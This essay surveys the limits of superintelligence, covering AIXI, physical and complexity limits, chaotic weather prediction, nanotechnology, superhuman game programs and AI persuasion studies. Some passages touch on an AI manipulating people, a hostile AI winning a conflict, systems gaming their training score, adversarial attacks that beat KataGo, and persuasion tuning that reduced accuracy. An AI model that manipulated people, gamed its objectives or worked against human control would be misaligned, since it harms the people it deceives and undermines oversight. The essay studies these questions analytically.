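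- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight that the environment gets. Each extra bit halves it, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20.

The weights reflect Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation that fits the data is best. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the next. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) object that "simple" is vague and say they know of no good reason to think simpler environments are more likely to be real.

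Deep Blue scores very low on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence because it can only play chess. Even a basic program that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards would score higher. Legg and Hutter don't know how a person would score, and suggest that some machine-learning algorithms might do comparatively well.

The agent with the highest possible score is called AIXI. It considers every computable environment that fits what it has seen, giving simpler ones more weight. It then works through all possible futures and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, because no program can work out K for every environment. Genewein and colleagues treat it as an endpoint that increasingly powerful systems could approach but never reach.

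This is a reason to expect room for improvement in any machine that people build, but it doesn't show how much of that improvement would matter. Nobody knows where people fall on the scale. AIXI also has the best average over all computable environments, but it isn't necessarily the best in any particular one, including the real world. A system could raise its score greatly without getting any better at medicine. Nobody can simply measure the score either, because a computer can only approach its exact value in the limit, as Legg and Veness (2011) point out in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*.

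A deeper problem with the scale is that K depends on the programming language used to describe the environments. The choice of language hardly matters for predicting a sequence, because switching languages changes the number of mistakes by at most a constant. But Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that it can matter a great deal for AIXI. They constructed a language that makes AIXI almost certain that departing from some arbitrary routine will end all future reward. AIXI therefore sticks to the routine and never discovers its mistake. Depending on the language, AIXI can score close to the minimum, and any ordinary program can score close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

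### Six kinds of limit

Genewein and colleagues list limits that would apply to any superintelligence:

| Kind of limit | Example | What it restricts |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | The speed of light; the least energy needed to erase a bit | Communication and computing |
| Real time | Organisms, economies and the weather run at their own pace | Experiments that no simulation can replace |
| Manipulating matter | Building things takes time, energy and materials | Manufacturing |
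| Ignorance | Every measurement has finite precision | Prediction and control |
| Complexity | Some problems may take an impractical number of steps | Exact solutions to hard problems |
| Logic | Gödel's incompleteness theorem; the halting problem | What any program can prove or decide |

They admit that the list doesn't settle whether a superintelligence could "cure" ageing or simulate a whole human brain. People face all six limits too, so a limit narrows the gap between people and machines only where people are already close to that limit.

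### Energy and distance

People are nowhere near the limit on energy. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature above absolute zero. A human brain runs on about 20 watts. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, that much power allows:

- 1.38 × 10^−23 × 300 × 0.693 = 2.87 × 10^−21 joules per bit erased
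- 20 ÷ (2.87 × 10^−21) = about 7 × 10^21 erasures a second

Carlsmith thought 10^15 operations a second would probably be enough to match a brain. On the brain's 20 watts, Landauer's limit would allow 7 million bit erasures for each of those operations. Even if each operation erased 100 bits, a 20-watt computer working at the limit could do the work of 70,000 brains. Today's chips are much further from the limit than the brain is. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, performs about 10^15 operations a second on 700 watts, 35 times the brain's power. A computer that never erased anything could in principle avoid Landauer's limit, but nobody has built a practical one.

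The speed of light matters more, at least for a very fast mind. A signal needs at least 67 milliseconds to travel halfway around the Earth. Yudkowsky and Soares consider it physically possible for a mind to run 10,000 times as fast as a person's, and to such a mind this delay would feel like 11 minutes. A system spread across the planet would therefore work more like an organisation whose members exchange messages than like a single mind. A system within one data centre could still work as a single mind, since light crosses 300 metres in a millionth of a second.

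### Hard problems and impossible ones

For some problems, the number of possible answers grows so fast that no computer could check them all. Suppose a shipping company wants to know whether some of its 100 crates together weigh exactly as much as a ship can carry. There are 2^100 possible selections. A data centre that checks 10^21 of them a second would need 40 years, and for 120 crates it would need about 42 million years. A computer a thousand times as fast could handle only ten more crates in the same time.

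Better thinking helps much more than faster hardware here. A well-known method splits the crates into two halves, lists the possible totals for each half and looks for a matching pair. This takes roughly 2^50 steps for 100 crates, which the data centre could finish in well under a second. But for 240 crates it takes about 2^120 steps, which would again keep the data centre busy for tens of millions of years.

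Most computer scientists believe, though no one has proved, that the worst cases of many such problems will always be impractical to solve. A stronger conjecture, the exponential time hypothesis, holds that the time needed to solve some of them must grow exponentially with the problem's size. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI systems from Anthropic and OpenAI produced candidate refutations of this hypothesis in 2026. If one of these is correct, some hard problems are easier than most experts thought, though they could still be hard.

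Even if the conjectures are true, they concern only the worst cases. Finding the shortest route through a set of points is a classic hard problem, yet in 2006 mathematicians found a route through 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved that none was shorter. Genewein and colleagues note that approximate answers are also often good enough and take far less computation. A superintelligence could also solve a different problem instead. For example, trying every possible 256-bit encryption key would take far more energy than the Sun will emit in its lifetime, even if each try erased just one bit at room temperature. An attacker could instead look for someone who knows the password.

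Logic sets firmer limits. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. If such a program existed, someone could write a second program that uses the first to predict whether the second will stop, then does the opposite, making the prediction wrong. Nobody can compute K in general either, because a program that did so could be used to solve the halting problem. A superintelligence therefore couldn't check every conceivable design for its successor, but it could choose a design simple enough to check, as programmers already do when they prove that particular programs work correctly.

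### Chaos and the weather

In *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, an essay for AI Impacts, Heninger and Johnson (2023) look for tasks at which even unlimited intelligence would do little better than people. Some are tasks that people already do almost perfectly, such as playing tic-tac-toe. Others are so hard that nobody could do them well, and the essay's main example is predicting a chaotic system. Small errors grow exponentially in such a system, so a forecast based on slightly wrong measurements soon becomes useless.

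Suppose that errors in a weather forecast double every two days, and that meteorologists start measuring the atmosphere a thousand times more precisely:

- 1,000 is about 2^10, so the initial error is now ten doublings smaller
- 10 doublings × 2 days = 20 more days of useful forecasts

If errors double every day, the same improvement extends the forecast by only 10 days. The gain is smaller if small errors grow faster than large ones, as they may when they begin inside a single thunderstorm. If the first halving of the initial error adds two days, the second adds one, and each later halving adds half as much as the one before, then the total gain stays below four days no matter how many halvings there are.

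Meteorologists have long put the limit of weather forecasting at about two weeks. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces this limit to a 1966 study of an early computer model in which errors doubled every five days, though it is often credited to Edward Lorenz, who made the "butterfly effect" famous. The paper also cites a 2019 estimate that making initial errors ten times smaller would extend useful forecasts for the middle latitudes to about 15 days.

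Their own experiment challenges the two-week limit. They used GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind, to forecast weather that had already happened. For 732 starting times in 2020, they repeatedly adjusted the initial conditions until the forecast matched the later weather as closely as possible. This cut the error at ten days by 86% on average. In a smaller set of longer runs, the adjusted forecasts remained useful for 27.5 days and were measurably better than unadjusted ones for 33 days.

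Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because the adjustments depend on knowing what happened next. The adjustments also partly compensate for GraphCast's own mistakes. When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted starting conditions to a different AI model, Pangu-Weather, the average improvement peaked at 21% on day four, compared with 62% for GraphCast on that day. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), they then adjusted GraphCast itself instead of the starting conditions, and the forecasts improved by a similar amount. A close match with past weather therefore can't show whether the original errors came from the measurements or the model.

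The experiment still weakens the case for a hard limit at two weeks. It adjusted only about 1.6% as many numbers as it had to match in the longest stretch of weather, so simple overfitting seems an unlikely explanation. Vonich and Hakim suggest that errors in small weather systems may affect large ones only weakly. But this version of GraphCast divides the world into squares one degree across, which are too large to represent thunderstorms, so it can't directly test whether errors that begin in storms spoil the forecast for a continent.

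Real forecasts show more modest progress. Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?* that AI weather models do very well up to about 15 days ahead. When they ran nine leading models for a simulated year, some became unstable, some drifted into unrealistic conditions and some failed to reproduce the seasons. In *S2S-JEPA*, Dong and Mengaldo (2026) forecast further ahead by predicting only the slowly changing parts of the weather. Their model roughly matches the leading European physics-based system, and beats it on several measures five to six weeks ahead.

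Dong and Mengaldo's result fits Heninger and Johnson's argument, which allows that the statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable when its exact course isn't. A superintelligence might be much better than people at finding these statistical patterns. But in some systems the statistics also change chaotically, which makes them unpredictable too.

### Steering without predicting

Several readers of Heninger and Johnson's essay on the forum LessWrong replied that intelligence is useful for more than prediction. People deal with the weather partly by building houses that can withstand whatever comes. In pinball, if each bounce multiplies an error in the ball's predicted position by five, an error the width of an atom grows to more than two centimetres after a dozen bounces. An expert player tries to keep the ball where the flippers can control it instead of calculating its path that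 far ahead. One reader suggested asking a superintelligence for plans that don't rely on impossible predictions.

Chaos can help an agent, since a tiny push at the right moment can have a large effect later, so it would not necessarily make a superintelligence weak. But the agent has to know the system precisely enough to choose the push, and must keep measuring and correcting, possibly while other agents work against it. If it can no longer do this, its control soon fades.

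The same considerations apply to manipulating people. Heninger and Johnson write that single neurons and small networks of them can behave chaotically, but whether the whole brain does is an open question. They think chaos probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable, which would make precise, long-term control of a person harder. This unpredictability would do little to protect people from ordinary persuasion. Con artists succeed without predicting what their victims will think next month, and an AI that talks to someone every day can adjust to their responses.

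### An apple in three frames

Yudkowsky has made a much bolder claim about how little data a superintelligence would need. He argues for it in *That Alien Message* (2008), a short story in which people on Earth receive a message from another world one picture at a time, with years between pictures. The long gaps give them time to work out a great deal about the senders from very little data. Yudkowsky adds that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame, though it might still think Newtonian mechanics more likely.

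Three frames contain plenty of raw data. A basic webcam picture of 640 by 480 pixels, with 24 bits per pixel, holds about 7.4 million bits. In principle, n bits of evidence can pick out one hypothesis among 2^n equally likely ones, and the basic equations of physics would take far fewer than 7 million bits to write down. Theory also supports the idea that an ideal reasoner could learn simple laws quickly. Leike and Hutter explain that when such a reasoner predicts a sequence of zeros and ones generated by a program, its number of mistakes is at most a fixed multiple of the length of the shortest program that generates the sequence.

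But most of those bits describe the colour of the apple and the noise in the camera. Three positions of the apple give a single acceleration, measured in pixels and frames unless something in the picture reveals the scale, and infinitely many laws would fit it. Near the Earth's surface, general relativity's corrections to Newton's theory are roughly one part in a billion, while a webcam measures position to perhaps one part in a thousand. The pictures would have to be about a million times sharper to favour general relativity.

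The superintelligence could still list general relativity as a possible theory because the equations are elegant. That makes Yudkowsky's literal claim hard to refute, but thinking of a theory is much easier than having reason to believe it. Physicists accepted general relativity because it explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit and predicted how much the Sun would bend starlight.

A conclusion's sample complexity is the amount of data needed to reach it. Someone who wants to know whether a coin lands heads 50% or 51% of the time, with at most a 5% chance of error either way, needs to plan for about 27,000 tosses. Better analysis can't reduce that number, though a cleverer experimenter might use a different measurement, such as weighing the coin. In practice, a superintelligence that had read the physics literature would lack data mainly on questions that people haven't investigated either.

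### Data that nobody has

Sometimes more data of the same kind would not help. Dominitz and Manski give the example of an American election poll from May 2024. Fewer than 1.4% of the people contacted answered, and 54.4% of those who did supported Donald Trump. The poll doesn't show whom the other 98.6% supported. If all of them supported Trump, his true support was 99.4%, and if none did, it was 0.7%. Polling ten times as many people with the same response rate would leave this range unchanged.

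Pollsters get a single figure by assuming that people who don't answer hold the same views as similar people who do. A weaker assumption gives a range. For example, if support in the two groups differs by at most five percentage points, Trump's support was between 49.5% and 59.3%. Intelligence can help choose a sensible assumption, but reasoning about the answers received can't prove it right. Medicine has the same problem, since nobody can observe how a patient who took one drug would have done on another. Randomised trials largely solve it if patients take their assigned drug and don't drop out.

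Dominitz and Manski go further and predict that AI built on current machine learning will not outperform people at choosing such assumptions. They base this largely on published machine-learning research, which mostly fills gaps with invented values and assumes that data go missing at random. That is a fair criticism of the methods but weak evidence about what an AI system could do, because a language model can read Manski's work and apply his methods. Dominitz and Manski also leave open the possibility that a new kind of AI might find an approach that people cannot yet imagine.

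Simulated data can help people make better use of what they already know, but it contains no new observations. Detailed records of the atmosphere go back only a few decades, so *Long-Range Distillation* (2025) used an AI weather model to generate more than 10,000 years of simulated climate and trained a second model on the result. Once adjusted to real conditions, the second model forecast about as well as the European system over weeks to months, and it improved with more simulated data. In controlled tests, it nearly matched the first model.

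A superintelligence could also collect different data. For example, Dominitz and Manski suggest filling gaps in an income survey with administrative records. Their argument therefore limits a system much less if it can run its own surveys and experiments, although some of those would be slow.

### The dispute over nanotechnology

Molecular nanotechnology is the most ambitious technology that writers commonly expect from a superintelligence. The engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed machines that would build objects by guiding reactive molecules into place one at a time. In Yudkowsky's story, the people on Earth learn the physics of the aliens' world from a distance and, at the end, design such machines for it.

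In *Nanosystems* (1992), Drexler calculated how stiff a tiny machine's arm would have to be to hit its target despite the shaking caused by heat. By the standard formula, an arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre wobbles by about 0.02 nanometres at room temperature, much less than the 0.15 nanometres between two bonded carbon atoms. He concluded that each device could perform more than a million operations a second, and that a factory made of them could assemble a one-kilogram object in under three hours.

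A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10^25 atoms. If each device in a factory placed a million atoms a second, the factory would need about 5 × 10^15 devices to place them all in about three hours. That is too many to build one by one, so the first devices would have to make more devices. A mistake in one device could then spread to its copies unless it was detected.

Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that such machines could not work. He said that controlling a chemical reaction means controlling all the atoms around it, and that there isn't room for that many mechanical fingers. He also said that atoms would stick to the fingers and could not be released. Drexler replied that his design needed no such fingers, and that ribosomes, the structures in cells that make proteins, already build complicated molecules reliably.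 In a published exchange in 2003, Smalley answered that ribosomes and enzymes work in water, which rules out many of the materials Drexler wanted to make. Drexler said his machines would work without water, guiding molecules mechanically.

Smalley's objections show that ordinary chemistry doesn't lead easily to Drexler's machines, but they don't prove that the machines are impossible. In 2003 a team at Osaka University used the tip of a microscope to pull a single silicon atom off a surface and put one back, by mechanical force alone. The team worked at very low temperature and came nowhere near a million reliable operations a second.

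The US National Research Council reviewed the question in *A Matter of Size* (2006). It accepted that people could calculate what such systems might do in theory, but concluded that nobody could reliably predict the speeds, error rates or efficiency they would eventually achieve, or which line of research would lead to them. The council recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations and connect them to the theory.

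The distinction in this twenty-year-old verdict still applies to projections about superintelligence. Drexler's calculations suggest that physics permits the machines. A superintelligence could check those calculations far more thoroughly than he could, and would probably find better designs. But simulating exactly how atoms bond is impractical for all but small groups of atoms, so a superintelligence would have to rely on approximations. Only experiments could show whether those were good enough for a machine that nobody had built.

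## Evidence from games and other fields that machines already lead

Programs overtook the best people at chess, Go and several other games years ago and have kept improving since. Games are one of the few places where researchers can measure ability above human level instead of projecting it. The rules are fixed, nobody disputes the result, and two programs can play each other thousands of times a day. Researchers don't need an answer key, because the stronger player wins more often.

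### Ratings above the human scale

The usual measure of skill at chess is the Elo rating, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. It predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings. A win counts as one point and a draw as half. If player A has rating R_A and player B has rating R_B, A's expected share of the points is:

E = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) ÷ 400))

A 200-point lead predicts 76% of the points. For an 800-point lead:

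- (R_B − R_A) ÷ 400 = −800 ÷ 400 = −2
- 10^−2 = 0.01
- E = 1 ÷ 1.01 = 0.99, or about 99% of the points

In May 2026 the chess program Stockfish 17.1 led the blitz list of CCRL (2026), a group that tests programs against one another, with a rating of 3792. Magnus Carlsen led the human list that month with 2840, according to *Sindarov Rises To No. 5, Erdogmus Becomes Youngest-Ever 2700* (2026). Taken at face value, the 952-point gap means Carlsen could expect about one draw in 120 games and no wins.

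Stockfish is certainly better than Carlsen, but nobody knows by exactly how many points, because their ratings aren't strictly comparable. Adding 500 points to everyone on a list would change none of its predictions, as Jones (2021) points out in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, so ratings are meaningful only among players who meet each other or have opponents in common. CCRL's programs play other programs, at two minutes a game plus one second a move, while Carlsen's rating comes from much longer games against people. Even CCRL's own lists can differ widely. In September 2026 Stockfish 18 was rated 4093 on one CCRL list and 3829 on another, both for variants of chess with shuffled starting positions, as Banks (2026) reported in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*.

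Comparing programs with earlier programs is safer. rebel13.nl's *ELO progression measured by year* tracks the rating of the best single-processor program on one of CCRL's slower lists. That rating rose from 2921 in 2006 to 3506 in 2021, about 39 points a year. By Elo's formula, the 2021 program would score 97% of the points against the 2006 one, which was already about as good as any human. Progress continued past the human level, where it might have stalled if the best human players had been close to perfect play.

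### How long machines took to pass people

Chess programs took about 49 years to go from beginner level to surpassing the best human players, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). That is slower than one would expect from Yudkowsky's claim that the gap between a village idiot and Einstein is tiny. A 1957 program played roughly like a beginner, with a rating of around 800. In 2006 the program Rybka reached 2902 on a Swedish list, when the highest human rating was Kasparov's 2851. Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov in 1997, but winning one match didn't make it the stronger player overall.

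AI also took decades to cross the range of human skill in other games. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) estimates that this took more than 30 years in Go, ending in 2017. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* gives about 38 years, though it notes that its historical sources are somewhat unreliable. For StarCraft, a video game in which players command armies in real time, *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) estimates that AI took about 21 years to go from beginner to high professional level. AI's apparent skill at StarCraft depends on whether it may give commands faster than a human hand can.

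Programs took only three years, from 2012 to 2015, to cross the range of human performance at recognising objects in photographs, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020). But few people practise this task, so nobody knows how good the best could become. The "trained human" in the comparison was the better of two annotators, and that person got 5.1% of the pictures wrong. Diagnosing an eye disease from images is a task that does have experts, and AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* finds that programs needed about ten years just to go from slightly below expert level to expert level.

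The blog post *Where the falling Einstein meets the rising mouse* treats chess programs' slow progress through the range of human skill as evidence against Yudkowsky's argument. That progress is good evidence that the human range is wide, but weaker evidence about how suddenly a future system could pass people, because the time it took depended on how fast hardware and methods improved over half a century. A new method running on powerful hardware can cover the same range in an afternoon.

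### What more computing buys

AlphaZero learned chess in 2017 without using any human games, starting from the rules and random moves. For each position, its neural network estimates which moves are promising and who is likely to win, and a search uses these estimates to explore what might follow. The search finds better moves than the network would alone, so training the network to imitate the search improves the network. The next search then uses the improved network.

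DeepMind reported that AlphaZero overtook the then-current version of the chess program Stockfish after four hours of training. It trained for nine hours in total, playing 44 million games against itself. It generated these games on 5,000 specialised chips, so a single chip would have needed more than two years to do the first four hours' work. In a later match of 1,000 games against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. It examined about 60,000 positions a second while Stockfish examined 60 million, so it won by judging positions better. Within chess, that is closer to Bostrom's quality superintelligence than to his speed superintelligence.

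Jones used the same method to measure how skill at Hex grows with computing power. In Hex, two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. He trained about 200 models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and ran about 700 million games using saved versions of them. He used a program that plays perfectly on these small boards as the fixed top of the skill scale.

For Hex players between random and perfect play, ten times the training compute added about 500 Elo points. At that rate, an 800-point lead would take about 40 times the compute. A player with twice its opponent's compute won roughly two-thirds of the time. Jones noticed the same two-thirds in a far simpler game, where each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute and the highest number wins. He suggests that skill at Hex might be determined by the number of strategies each side picks from, but says the match could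 be a coincidence.

These results fit Thorstad's objection that exponential growth in computing brings only linear improvement. But in Hex, each tenfold increase in compute multiplied the odds of winning by about 18, so "linear" improvement quickly turned an even contest into a hopeless one.

Jones also found no sudden jumps, and results on small boards predicted those on larger ones well. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes work that found similar scaling in Connect Four and Pentago. In Jones's Hex experiments, however, each extra row and column of the board multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven.

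### When headroom runs out

Once a program plays perfectly, more intelligence can't improve its results against another perfect player. Draughts reached this point in 2007, when a Canadian team worked out how either side can force a draw from the starting position. Play had already been close to perfect for some time. In 1994, the program Chinook and the world champion, Marion Tinsley, drew all six games they played before Tinsley withdrew from the match because of illness.

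Chess is far from solved, but the best programs draw most of their games against each other. The forum thread *Diary STC rating list* reports that 63.7% of one set of 30,000 games between leading programs were draws. Extra hardware also adds little playing strength now. Doubling the number of processor cores adds 3–5 Elo points, according to the title of another thread, *Top programs get today 3-5 elo from core doubling*, while doubling training compute added about 150 points in Jones's experiment. These are different kinds of compute, so the comparison is rough.

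Frequent draws don't prove that the programs are near perfection, because two similar programs may draw when neither can find the other's mistakes. One contributor to the second thread points out that an older Stockfish also drew most of its games against itself, and a later version with a neural network was measurably better.

AI Impacts adds that even a draughts program that never loses could get better at beating weaker players. Perfect play guarantees at least a draw, but a program can play perfectly without choosing the safe move most likely to confuse a person.

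### Winning with fewer pieces

In odds games, the stronger chess player starts without one of its pieces, so these games are a rare measure of how far skill can make up for fewer resources. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program that learns by AlphaZero's method. Its odds versions had played more than a million games on the website Lichess by December 2025, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025).

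A program that is a knight down and plays the objectively best moves will usually lose slowly to a good player, who can exchange pieces until the extra knight decides the game. An article on Lichess explains that Leela therefore avoids exchanges, even when this makes its position worse. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler writes that creating and maintaining tension matters much more in these games than finding the best move, and that Leela often has to give up additional pawns to do this.

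This works very well against people who are short of time. Leela won 178 of about 180 knight-odds games played at one minute plus one second a move, and drew the other two, according to *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess*. Further results are in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2024), by the chess programmer Larry Kaufman (posting as lkaufman), and in two more posts by the Leela Chess Zero project, *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) and *Leela odds challenges on Lichess queen for knight double knight odds* (2026).

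| Leela's handicap | Opponents | Time for the game + per move | Games | Leela's share of the points | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Players rated 2600–2800 on Lichess | 3 min + 2 s | 140 | 98% | lkaufman |
| Knight | Fabiano Caruana, a leading grandmaster | 3 min + 2 s | 9 | 94% | lkaufman |
| Knight | Grandmaster Awonder Liang | 3 min + 2 s | 10 | 80% | Leela Chess Zero |
| Knight | Grandmaster Joel Benjamin | 60 min + 30 s | 8 scheduled | Lost the match | lkaufman |
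| Rook | Grandmasters in the world top 50 | 3 min + 2 s, mostly | 59 | 75% | Leela Chess Zero |
| Rook | Players with an average rating of 2166 | 90 min + 30 s | 31 | 71% | Leela Chess Zero |
| Queen, against an opponent without a knight | International masters and a grandmaster | 3 min, or less with added seconds | 300 | Over 86% | Leela Chess Zero |

Liang also played four games outside the three-minute section of his match, winning one and drawing three. The match was due to begin at ten minutes plus five seconds a move. Benjamin had an hour for each game, while Leela moved at the pace of a one-minute game. Benjamin won the match, though Leela scored evenly when it started without its king's knight. Kaufman concluded that beating grandmasters at this speed and handicap was a realistic near-term goal.

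The rook games show the effect of time most clearly. Leela's blitz results correspond to a rating of 2909, higher than any human has reached in classical chess. Its results in long games correspond to 2321, well below the usual grandmaster level. The project estimates the drop at about 600 points, while the usual difference in quality between the two speeds is closer to 500.

A much better player can therefore win from far behind, especially against opponents who have to act quickly. This supports the projection that a superintelligence could win a conflict despite having fewer resources, but chess may be a poor guide to how large a disadvantage it could overcome. Benjamin knew from the first move that he was in a contest, and he could see every piece on the board. People facing a hostile AI might not know what resources it had or what it wanted. But they could also do things that the rules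 of chess forbid, such as cutting off the AI's electricity.

### Losing to a weak player

Elo ratings assume that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A will usually beat C. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, found an exception. They trained an adversary against a fixed copy of KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The training took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo, and the adversary could use KataGo's network to predict its replies.

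The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo playing at a setting well above the best human level. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions before each move, which can take more than an hour per move. Yet the adversary plays Go badly enough that human amateurs beat it.

In Go, a player captures a group of stones by surrounding it completely. The adversary's one trick is to lure KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then surround the ring. KataGo misjudges such rings and typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. An expert player on the team learned the trick from the game records and then beat a top-ranked KataGo program in more than 90% of games without a computer's help. He won even after giving it nine extra stones at the start, which would normally make the program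 unbeatable.

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its practice games from ring positions. The original adversary almost stopped winning, but after more training it was back to 47% against the improved program. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences:

- More training on ring positions left KataGo's version of May 2024 losing 56% of games to a new adversary, even when it searched 65,536 positions a move.
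- Nine rounds of alternately improving the attacker and the defender produced a program that beat the earlier attackers. A fresh attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's compute, won 81% of games at a lower search setting.
- Replacing KataGo's type of neural network with a quite different one didn't remove the weakness.

Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause is training by self-play, because a program that plays only copies of itself gets no practice against strategies it would never use. Beginners easily learn to defend against the trick.

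These experiments suggest that a superintelligence might not be better than people at everything in its field. They give less reason to think that people could find its weaknesses. Players and researchers had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited this flaw until a machine found it. The attackers could also practise against a copy that never changed. A system that learned from each defeat, or that nobody else could copy, would be harder to beat this way.

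### Predicting the shapes of proteins

AlphaFold, from DeepMind, is the best-known case of a machine taking a clear lead in a scientific task. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape that largely determines what it does. Finding that shape in a laboratory can take months or years. The CASP competition, held every two years since 1994, tests how well teams can predict these shapes. The test is nearly as clean as a game because teams receive the sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories have found but not yet published.

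In 2020, the second version of AlphaFold predicted the backbone of a typical protein to within about one ångström, roughly the width of an atom. The next best method was off by almost three ångströms. DeepMind later released predictions for more than 200 million proteins, far more than laboratories could have worked through. AlphaFold is superhuman in a different way from AlphaZero, because people were never much good at working out these shapes by thought alone. The more useful comparison is with laboratory experiments. AlphaFold is faster and cheaper than they are, but not generally more accurate.

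The two systems also learned from very different data. AlphaZero produced its own games, and the rules determined who had won. Protein structures can't be checked this way, because accurately simulating how each protein folds would take far too much computing. AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had measured and deposited in a public archive since 1971. It also compares each protein with related sequences from other organisms, because amino acids that touch tend to change together during evolution. Its accuracy falls when few related sequences are available.

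DeepMind improved AlphaFold by having it predict the shapes of about 350,000 more protein sequences and then training on its most confident predictions. This worked only because the model making the predictions had been trained on real measurements, which came from half a century of laboratory work. Fields that lack such an archive can't simply copy AlphaFold's success. AlphaFold's predictions are also only one step towards a useful result. AI-designed drugs, for instance, still have to go through clinical trials.

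### From games to open-ended work

The most general lesson from games is that the best human performance has no special status, as Sotala argued. But how far machines could surpass it has to be measured for each task. The room for improvement is large in chess and Go, nonexistent in tic-tac-toe, and may be small in persuasion or forecasting.

The speed of AlphaZero's progress is much harder to transfer to other fields. Mathematics and programming come closest to games, because a computer can check a formal proof or run a program against tests in seconds, so a system can make millions of attempts. Even there, somebody has to decide which theorems are worth proving and which programs are worth writing. Running a company or choosing a research programme has no agreed score, and the results may take years and depend on luck. A system trained on whatever score is available may also learn to raise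 it without achieving what it was meant to measure. Even when the score matches the goal, weaknesses can remain. KataGo was trained to win, which was exactly what its makers wanted, yet its blind spot survived millions of practice games.

Medicine has clearer goals than business, but training a system on treatments the way DeepMind trained AlphaZero on chess would take something like 44 million clinical trials. The main American registry lists a little over half a million studies of all kinds, many of which did not test a treatment.

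## Experiments on persuasion, forecasting and hacking

Outside games, researchers can test parts of the abilities that Bostrom called superpowers by measuring whether a conversation changes someone's mind, whether a predicted event happens, and whether a program breaks into a computer network. The persuasion and forecasting results also help test a prediction that even very advanced AI would have little advantage over people in these areas.

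### A prediction that AI won't pull ahead

Bostrom's superintelligence would excel at social manipulation and strategizing. But in *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) predict that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at "forecasting geopolitical events (say elections)" or "persuading people to act against their own self-interest". They apply this prediction particularly to teams of people, and especially to teams with simple automated tools.

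Their reason is that chance plays a large part in both tasks, so even the best forecaster would make some errors. They think trained people, unlike chess players, are already close to the best performance possible.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, says these predictions are already false or soon will be. But they cover only talking people into acting against their own interests, which is much harder than changing their opinion of a policy, and beating a team with software, which is harder than beating one person without it. Few experiments so far have tested these harder tasks.

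### What makes a model persuasive

The largest experiments on AI persuasion come from a group centred on the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk by text with one of 19 language models. Each person rated their agreement with a political opinion from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. In between, the model argued for a set position on that issue, one of 707 in the study, over two to ten exchanges. The effect is the difference between the final ratings and those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

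The most persuasive commercial model, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, shifted people's opinions by nearly 12 points. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average and were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. A month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

This study had no human persuaders, so it can't show whether AI was better than people. Its value for projections is that it shows what made some models more persuasive than others. Ten times the training compute added only about 1.6 points. At that rate, adding another 10 points would take:

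- 10 ÷ 1.59 = 6.3 tenfold increases
- 10^6.3 = about 2 million times the compute

Even that may be optimistic, because among models that companies had refined in their own ways, larger ones weren't reliably more persuasive.

Refinement after the main training mattered more. Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points. The researchers trained a separate model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. The chatbot then wrote at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one predicted to persuade most. This raised the persuasive effect of a small open model that could run on a laptop from about 6 points to 9, matching a much larger commercial model from the year before.

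In these experiments, tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point to their persuasive effect on average. Models told to provide facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models simply told to be persuasive. Each extra checkable claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. The same methods also made the models less accurate.

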